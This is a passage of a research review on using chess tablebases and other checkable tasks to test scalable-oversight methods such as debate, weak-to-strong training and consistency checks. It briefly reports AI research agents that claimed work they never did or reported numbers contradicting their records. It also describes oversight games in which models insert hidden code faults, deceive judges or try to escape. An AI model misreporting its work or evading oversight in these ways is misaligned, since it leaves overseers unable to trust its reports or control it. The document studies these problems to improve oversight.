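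The methods of Jenner and colleagues would add a second kind of evidence. If a network trained on wins of length up to 10 plays well at length 15, researchers can check whether its internal activity represents moves further ahead than training required. If it does, the network has probably extended its lookahead. If it plays equally well without any trace of those moves, it becomes more likely that the network has learned a general rule.

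Running the same test on several games would help most. These could range from the stone game, which has a simple rule, to Jansen's randomly connected games, which have none. In the random games, a model trained only on short wins should do no better than chance on wins longer than the training limit, unless it looks ahead through the connections. If a network's accuracy in KQKR fell as steeply as in the random games, its success on short wins would reflect little general understanding of the ending.

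## Oversight experiments in which the right answer is known but withheld

Experimenters could also use a tablebase to measure how well a weak overseer judges a stronger adviser. The overseer is shown a chess ending and a claim about it, such as "rook to a2 wins", from a much stronger player or program, and accepts or rejects the claim. The experimenter then checks the verdict against a tablebase that neither the overseer nor the adviser may consult.

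In many oversight experiments, human experts supply the withheld answer. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) presents a design called sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model on a task they can't do reliably alone and experts judge the outcome. The researchers then change the method of supervision and repeat the experiment. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses this design with people who want software but can't fully specify it. An expert who took no part in the work judges how well the resulting document matches what the user wanted.

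Sandwiching only works for tasks that the experts can judge, while a tablebase can settle a claim about a 549-move win. A tablebase also lets the experimenter make exactly half of the adviser's claims false, so that an overseer who always agrees scores 50%. If the adviser is nearly always right, an overseer can get a high score by agreeing every time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which human judges who got special forms of assistance with an already very accurate model did no better overall than judges who only talked to the model. In earlier studies where debate had helped, the advisers in the comparison group argued for the right answer only half the time.

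### The share of the gap recovered

The usual measure of success is

share recovered = (accuracy with help − accuracy alone) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy alone).

If an overseer is right 60% of the time alone and 78% with help, and perfect play scores 100%, the help closes 18/40 = 45% of the gap. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* calls this share the performance gap recovered, but uses the score of a strong model trained on the true answers as the upper limit. If that model scored 84%, the same overseer would have recovered 18/24 = 75% of the gap. A tablebase fixes the upper limit at 100%, which makes different experiments easier to compare.

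Researchers should report the share separately for each range of distances to the win, because the average can hide a failure on long wins.

| Positions | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with help | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short wins | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Long wins | 50% | 56% | 12% |
| All | 60% | 78% | 45% |

The help hardly works on long wins, where the overseer needs it most. If 80% of the positions were short wins, the overall share would rise to 74% with the same overseer and help. Drawn positions have no distance to a win, so they need a separate group.

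The share of the gap recovered is also unstable when the overseer needs little help. An overseer who improves from 98% to 99% has recovered half of the gap to 100%, but on a hundred positions that is only one more correct answer. Studies should therefore report both accuracies alongside the share.

Salant and Spenkuch's experiment with online chess players already covers the part without help, since the players judged highlighted moves without an adviser.

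### Checking a claimed win

The proof that a move wins is a tree covering every reply the opponent could make. If the opponent has 10 possible replies each time, a win in 5 moves has up to 10⁴ = 10,000 lines.

One good reply is enough to refute a false claim, but someone must then show that the reply works. A claim that a position is drawn requires two proofs, one that White can avoid losing and one that Black can.

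*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to avoid checking the whole tree. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one was more truthful and useful. In a chess ending, one debater could claim that White wins and the other could deny it, and they would then play the position out. For a win in 5, the judge follows nine plies and only has to recognise checkmate.

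The judge can rely on one line of play instead of the whole tree because each debater picks the move that is hardest to answer. A perfect White can answer any move by Black if the claim is true, and a perfect Black can keep White from winning if it is false. Irving and colleagues give the example of Go, where a novice can't judge a move by AlphaZero but can count the score after two copies of the program have finished the game. They also prove more generally that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. This includes perfect play in any game whose length is suitably limited.

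The argument assumes that both debaters are very strong. For example, Walter Browne failed to beat BELLE from a won position, so a judge who treated the game as a debate would have rejected the true claim that the position was won. A weak defender can also let a false claim succeed. For debates about open questions, Irving and colleagues' argument also requires that lying be harder than refuting a lie, which they say has to be tested in each setting.

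A debate can also be too short. A 100-ply debate, for example, could not reach the mate in the 549-move win. Irving and colleagues suggest letting a debater argue that the question can't be settled in time. The debaters then play on, one trying to finish quickly and the other to hold out, and the judge accepts the argument if the game is still going at the limit. In a 100-ply debate, wins more than 100 plies from mate should get this verdict, and a tablebase with DTM values shows which wins those are.

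In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the original debate scheme assumes the honest debater can simulate AI systems for an exponential number of steps. They designed new forms of debate in which the honest debater needs far less computation, even if the dishonest one uses an exponential amount. A chess experiment could measure how much limited computing power hurts the honest side by having it play from a tablebase in one condition and from a limited search in another.

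Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. Debate raised this to 88.9% if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and to 74.4% otherwise. The result depends heavily on that rule, since debate closed 73% of the gap to perfect accuracy with it and 37% without it. The debaters also had information that the judge lacked. In a chess ending, the judge sees the whole board and lacks only skill, which is closer to the problem of overseeing a stronger system.

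### Chess puzzles with a weak teacher

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* used a small language model as the overseer. This model learned from chess puzzles with their true solutions, then predicted the first move of new ones. A larger model trained on these predictions as labels, including the wrong ones, and the researchers tested it against the solutions listed by Lichess. Lichess creates its puzzles with the help of an engine, so these solutions did not come from a tablebase.

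When the teacher and student were close in size, the student could recover more than 40% of the gap, but with the smallest teachers it recovered almost none. For a given teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap in chess but a larger share on language tasks. Adding two models of intermediate size, each of which taught the next, helped considerably in chess, especially for the largest students, but only slightly in preliminary tests on language tasks.

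The study also shows how easily withheld answers can influence a result. On language tasks, using the true answers to decide when to stop training raised the recovered share by about 15 percentage points. The researchers did not count this as a valid method, but they checked their other methods against the true answers many times during development. As a safeguard, they set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks. A tablebase study could similarly reserve whole endings until the methods are final.

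In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) got much better results by discarding most of the teacher's labels. They trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether a label was right, and kept only the labels it rated most likely to be right. In one experiment, the teacher solved 6.9% of the test puzzles, but about 95% of the labels they kept matched the listed solutions. The student was a much larger model, Qwen3-14B.

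| Training data for the student | Test puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Teacher's labels, puzzles chosen at random | 38.1% |
| Teacher's labels, most trusted puzzles | 44.1% |
| Listed solutions, the same trusted puzzles | 43.6% |
| Listed solutions, ordinary set of puzzles | 39.9% |

The student trained on trusted labels beat the one trained on an ordinary set of correct solutions. The third row shows that this advantage came mostly from the choice of puzzles. The student recovered 110% of the gap by the paper's measure, which is possible only because the upper limit was another trained model rather than perfect play.

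Uzunoğlu and colleagues also measure the gap from the untrained student's score, which was zero on these puzzles, instead of from the teacher's. In a different model family, the teacher solved 28.5% of the puzzles, the student 41.5%, and a student trained on correct solutions 54.5%. By the published measure, the student closed 76% of the gap. That share falls to 50% if the gap is measured from the teacher's score, and to 18% if the upper limit is also changed to perfect solving.

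This experiment did not fully withhold the truth either, because the trust network learned from Lichess puzzles with listed solutions. Such examples may not exist for tasks beyond human ability. A tablebase study could train the network only on short wins and test whether it still recognises correct labels on long ones, using the kind of split described in "Training on short wins and testing on long ones".

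The listed solutions were also imperfect. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues used Stockfish to check trusted moves that had been counted as wrong, it often rated them above the listed solution. A puzzle with two winning moves may list only one, but a tablebase would show that both win.

Other follow-ups don't fill this gap. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models, but on 15 language tasks. *Transcendence* (2024) describes chess models that play better than the people whose games they learned from, which is a related effect but doesn't involve an overseer.

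### Honest and dishonest advisers

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes testing chess players on advice they cannot fully trust. The adviser wants the player either to win or to lose, and the player knows only the probability of each. The player chooses a move before hearing the advice, then may keep it or switch to a suggested one, which shows whether the advice changed the decision. The experiment is also meant to find how high the probability of an honest adviser must be before the player starts to listen.

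A player can be right to follow an adviser who is probably lying. If only one of 20 legal moves wins, a player who picks at random finds it 5% of the time, so an adviser who is honest 10% of the time is still worth following. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest leaving hopeless positions out of the experiments, because the player has nothing to lose there by taking the advice. They also warn that perfect endgame play can look so strange that an honest adviser may seem dishonest.

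*Deception Chess* describes the first of two games with human advisers organised by Zane, a member of the online forum LessWrong. A player called Alex faced the program Komodo 12 at a modest strength. He had three advisers, two of whom secretly wanted him to lose. Alex won, but afterwards he thought it 70% likely that one of the dishonest advisers, Aphyer, was the honest one. He had also rejected a winning sacrifice that the honest adviser suggested, because it looked suspicious.

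Aphyer had planned to earn Alex's trust before betraying him, but the program played so badly that there was no time. At move 21, Aphyer invented a danger to the queen to talk Alex out of what seemed the best move. An engine later showed that the danger was real and that Aphyer's advice had kept Alex from making a serious mistake.

In the second game, a beginner lost to a weaker version of the program after following a dishonest adviser's suggestion under time pressure. Afterwards he correctly named both dishonest advisers, although he had not known that there were two. The player in the first game had trusted the wrong person and still won. The result of a full game depends on too many other things to measure oversight well, and two games would be too few in any case.

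Judging one move at a time avoids this problem. Chris Land proposed a game, close to the tablebase design, in which advisers discuss a single move and the player sees a "perfect" answer only afterwards. Land adds that almost any human advice, even when honest, can look deceptive against a strong opponent.

Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, tried a similar format on the same forum and wrote both the honest and the dishonest arguments himself. In one position, a reader questioned both sides and then chose the dishonest side's move with 75% confidence. Stockfish rated White two pawns ahead after the honest side's move and two pawns behind after the other. This was not a fair test of debate, because the two sides answered only the reader's questions and couldn't reply to each other, so the honest side couldn't refute the lie.

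In the other position, a reader with an estimated rating of 1450 couldn't spot hidden traps once a line went three or more moves deep. The two recommended moves were also close in strength, and a player rated 2100 preferred the one that Willis considered weaker. A tablebase would make it easy to find positions where one move wins and the other only draws.

Advisers might be easier to judge if they gave general reasons instead of long sequences of moves. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tested whether such reasons help a simple program choose between moves. The program scored a position by checking it for ten motifs taken from language models' explanations. It agreed with Stockfish more often when it used sets of motifs that generalized better by the paper's own measure (correlation 0.66). This suggests that the better explanations contain real chess knowledge, but the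 experiment didn't test whether they help a person detect bad advice.

### Oversight as the skill gap grows

Engels and colleagues studied how the chance of successful oversight depends on the skill gap between the overseer and its opponent. They gave each language model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent trying to defeat oversight, and compared both with its general rating from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. They expected the overseer and opponent ratings to stay flat for weak models, rise with general ability, and level off once a model had mastered the task.

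They first checked this on a game much like the stone game, in which two players take turns raising a count by 1 to 4 and whoever reaches 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings roughly followed the expected curve, levelling off once the models found the winning strategy. This result supports the curve but doesn't test oversight, because nobody had to judge a claim.

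The four oversight games had no tablebase. The last column gives the estimated success rate when the overseen model's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's.

| Game | Overseer's task | What decides the result | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | find the secret killer among the players | the roles assigned at the start | 13.5% |
| Debate | choose between two answers | the answer key of a question set | 51.7% |
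| Backdoor Code | spot a hidden fault in a program | tests and the record of what was inserted | 10.0% |
| Wargames | keep a simulated AI from escaping | a language model acting as narrator | 9.4% |

The 51.7% for debate is hardly better than chance, since a judge who guesses would be right half the time, though it is far higher than the other three figures. All four figures come from fitted curves and allow for oversight in several steps, in which each model that passes oversight helps to oversee a stronger one.

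Whether extra steps help depends on how well the overseer does against an equal. Suppose the overseer's general rating is 400 points below that of the model it oversees, and skill in the oversight game rises point for point with general rating. If neither side has an advantage at equal ratings, the Elo formula gives the overseer a 9% chance of success in a single step. With two steps of 200 points, the chance is 24% at each step but only 6% for both. If the overseer instead has a 400-point advantage against an equal, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, the chance is 76% at each and 58% for both, so the intermediate model helps.

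In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often because more of their hidden faults worked, although the ones that worked were no harder to spot. The overall success rate therefore reflects both skill at the task and skill at deception. In a tablebase experiment, the experimenters could prepare false claims of any difficulty in advance, so the adviser's chess ability would no longer affect the result.

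### Experiments that nobody appears to have run

None of these oversight experiments took its ground truth from a tablebase. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025), which has language models set each other questions with checkable answers, suggests asking for the best move according to the Syzygy tables. Its own experiments didn't allow the external software this requires. At least four experiments still seem to be missing:

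- people or weak models judging a stronger adviser's claims about endings, with accuracy reported for each range of distances
- debates about endings, with debaters of different strengths and a limit on length, to count how often a true claim loses or a false one wins
- weak-to-strong training on a small model's endgame labels, with a test that accepts every move that keeps the game value
- overseers and advisers at several levels of skill, to show how the effect of the skill gap changes with distance

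Each would need many more judgements than the forum games provided. To reliably distinguish 56% accuracy from 50% on long wins, an experimenter would need about 1,100 independent judgements with help and another 1,100 without it. That seems feasible, since almost 4,000 players took part in Salant and Spenkuch's experiment. But judging an adviser's arguments would take longer than judging a highlighted move, especially in a debate.

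## Whether results from solved games carry over to open-ended tasks

Suppose a large experiment on chess endings finds that judges of debates often reject true claims about long wins. Should this worry a company that plans to supervise its AI systems by debate, if those systems will write software and research reports rather than answer questions about chess endings?

The case for worrying about an oversight method that fails at chess is that chess makes the overseer's job easy in most respects. The claims are precise, the judge and the debaters see the same board, and an experimenter can repeat the test thousands of times. Most importantly, the experimenter can use a tablebase to find the overseer's mistakes, even in positions that no person understands. Hardly any other task allows this. A method that fails under these conditions would need some special advantage to succeed on vaguer tasks,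 where its mistakes might also go unnoticed.

Some methods do have such an advantage. For example, having the overseer ask for the adviser's reasons and judge them could fail in chess but work on contracts. According to Jansen, many of the distances in KQKR have no short explanation, so an honest adviser may have little to offer beyond long lines of moves. But if the question is whether a tenant may leave early, the adviser can point to a clause in the lease for the overseer to read.

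Solved games can partly test this objection, because some of them have short reasons. For example, the first player wins from 1,001 stones by always leaving a multiple of four. If overseers can't tell an honest adviser from a liar even in that game, a lack of short reasons doesn't explain the failure. If they succeed with the stones but fail with queen against rook, the failure is much weaker evidence about leases.

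### What the board leaves out

An oversight method's success in chess is less likely to carry over to open-ended tasks than its failure, because solved games have several features that help the overseer and that open-ended tasks lack.

Chess has fixed rules, so the judge of a chess debate can tell at once whether a move is legal, and a player can't claim to have made a move that isn't on the board. Research has no comparable rules to prevent false claims about what was done. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine AI agents write 15 papers each, following up on research directions from scientists at US national laboratories. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its records. Success in chess debates would not show that judges can spot false claims like these.

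A chess claim is also either right or wrong, since the game has only three results, so one good refutation settles a debate. In a research paper, a mistake may ruin the argument or hardly matter, and a debater who finds a real but trivial flaw might persuade the judge to reject good work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' human authors to grade the results. One agent's paper got 3 out of 4 for originality and 1 out of 4 for clarity. The share of the gap recovered has no obvious meaning for grades like these.

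Both players in chess have complete information, but an AI agent that has spent a week working on a company's software has seen many things that its overseer has not. This difference mainly casts doubt on whether findings about how large a skill gap an overseer can bridge carry over from games. Outside games, part of the gap is in information, and more skill at the task would not close that part.

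Chess players are direct opponents, so each benefits from exposing the other's errors. A second AI system has no such incentive unless its developers train one into it. Findings about debate therefore don't extend to the simpler arrangement of one model checking another. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied how often two models accept the same false claim, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

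Nobody disputes what counts as a good result in chess. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. Suppose that each paper has a right decision, that each committee finds it with the same probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. Then

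2p(1 − p) = 0.25,

which gives p ≈ 0.85. A perfect overseer graded against one committee would appear to be wrong 15% of the time. This threatens any finding that rests on an accuracy score, including the weak-to-strong results, because above about 85% the score would no longer separate better overseers from worse ones.

Enumeration gives a tablebase the answer for every position, whether or not a person could have solved it. In most fields, the hard problems with known answers are the ones that somebody managed to solve. Findings about easy-to-hard generalization may therefore not extend to unsolved problems, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge about their own results. Open-ended work may also lack a fixed set of next steps to examine, which matters for models that extend their skill by looking ahead one step at a time.

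These differences between chess and open-ended tasks mostly weaken the evidence from methods that succeeded in chess. They give much less reason to discount a method's failure in chess, unless the method depends on short reasons.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics also has answers that are known with certainty. A proof checker such as Lean, like the theorem prover that Hurd used on small chess tables, accepts only valid steps, so people can trust the result without understanding the proof. AI systems have produced checked proofs for problems that had been open for decades. An experimenter could show an overseer one of these theorems alongside its negation, let two advisers argue, and know which of them was right. The advisers could also argue in words, which most chess endings don't allow.

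Unlike a tablebase, which separates wins from draws, a proof checker can't classify a statement that has no known proof. The statement may be false, impossible to prove or just hard to prove. Proofs also don't supply a scale like distance to a win. The length of a known proof is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest one, and it depends on which results the checker's library already contains. For example, a theorem that takes 500 lines to prove takes one line once someone adds it to the library.

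The certainty also covers only the formal statement, and someone has to check that it means the same as the original problem. *FormaRL* (2025) tested automatic checks of translations into formal statements. The checks did reasonably well on a simpler set of problems, but on more complex mathematics they accepted fewer of the correct translations and caught fewer of the wrong ones. Chess tables have only a mild version of this problem, such as leaving out the castling rule.

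### Looking for contradictions

When no answer key exists, an overseer can look for answers that contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this as a way to find errors in systems that are better than any human judge. If two questions must have the same answer and the system gives different answers, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

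"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tests Leela Chess Zero with 400 search simulations per position. Leela rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling rights can't change the result, and neither can playing the only legal move, so if Leela's rating of a player's chances changes, at least one of the two ratings is wrong.

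| Change to the position | Positions tested | Ratings more than 0.05 apart | Ratings more than 0.5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a pawnless board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but after that move it put Black's chance at 0%. Searching eight times as much reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that looked for bad cases found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling did.

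Stockfish also gave inconsistent results, but these may reveal little about its real weaknesses. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated an earlier study that had limited Stockfish to searching ten plies ahead. With deeper searches and positions from real games, the engine was much more consistent. They traced most of the remaining differences to the order in which it examines moves, and concluded that this was "not a bug".

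Language models do far worse. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate 500 pawnless positions and the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. Even the best model gave ratings within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs, and the models often called the rotated position illegal.

Systems that are more consistent also tend to be more accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) found correlations of 0.66 and 0.85 between one overall measure of inconsistency and forecasting error on two sets of questions. But adjusting a forecaster's answers to remove contradictions did not reliably make them more accurate. A forecaster can also pass a consistency check without being accurate. For example, if it answers 50% to every question, its probabilities for an event and its opposite always add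 up to 100%.

Consistency is less helpful for finding a given system's errors. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) asked GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several variants of finance questions. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1, a common threshold for trusting an answer. In more than three quarters of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

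### Measuring what the checks miss

Fluri and colleagues could not determine what share of Leela's errors their checks caught, because their positions had at least eight pieces and complete tablebases stop at seven. With one piece fewer on each side, the pawnless positions would have six pieces, and researchers could use a tablebase to calculate that share.

1. Choose random pawnless positions with six pieces, with equal numbers from each range of distances and a separate group of draws.
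2. Turn off the engine's own access to tablebases and ask it whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss.
3. Ask again about the seven rotated and reflected versions.
4. Flag the position if the eight answers are not all the same.
5. Look up the true value.

The result is

share caught = wrong answers flagged / all wrong answers,

counting only the answers to the original positions. If the engine is wrong about 1,000 positions and the check flags 300 of them, it catches 30%. In the other 700, the engine gives the same wrong answer eight times.

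Gorbett and colleagues did something similar with language models and labelled statements. They paired each false claim with its opposite, for example "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" with "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they both accept the true claim too. An overseer who knows no arithmetic can be sure the models share an error in those 6 pairs, because they have contradicted themselves. The overseer can't distinguish the other 4 errors from correct answers. In the tests, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. For classifiers that read the models' internal activity, the range was 5% to 77%.

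A tablebase could also show whether the share of errors the check catches depends on the distance to the win. The share probably falls in long wins. An engine that searches 20 plies ahead and scores every unresolved position as a draw will score all eight versions of a 100-ply win as draws, so the check will miss the error. It is important to control for difficulty because it confounds the link between consistency and correctness, as *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found for AI agents. That study had to estimate difficulty from how often the models themselves were right, whereas a tablebase provides distance and blunder potential.

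The check that programmers run on a finished tablebase also tests consistency, but it is much stronger because it leads back to positions where the rules decide the result. A forecast about 2035 can also be checked against a fact, but not until 2035.

### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, success in solved games is becoming a worse guide to what AI systems can do elsewhere, because few tasks are easier to verify than a chess endgame.

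Their evidence includes the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, including Kapoor. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. They did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and responded to criticism by adding caveats. In Welleck's larger test, none of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions.

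These results are good evidence of a gap, but they don't show whether it is growing because they don't track it over time. The gap may also have causes other than whether anyone can check the result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper. Success was easy to measure, yet the best attempt achieved only 15% of the published method's improvement. Coming up with new ideas may be the hard part, even when a computer can score them.

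The gap is also a reason to keep using games. The researchers who graded the agents' papers were confident that the papers were bad, rating their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. Overseers are still better than AI systems at this kind of research, so it can't yet show what happens when overseers are worse. Experiments on that question need tasks where machines are already ahead.

Some people expect AI systems to close the gap. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, cites an expert who thinks that tighter control software around the model would fix some of the agents' problems. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures occurred. Agents do better on shorter tasks. OpenAI says its agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's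 *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). The questions in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues had taken the human authors months.

An oversight method could carry over to open-ended tasks even if the skill of the AI systems doesn't. Fluri and colleagues tested language models the same way they tested chess engines, by looking for inconsistent answers. When they asked GPT-4 for the probability of an event and of its opposite, the two added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2 in 10.9% of cases. They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide whether suspects should get bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it refused bail but changed its decision when they made the suspect's criminal record worse. The method therefore finds errors outside chess, but nobody can count the errors it missed in the bail decisions.
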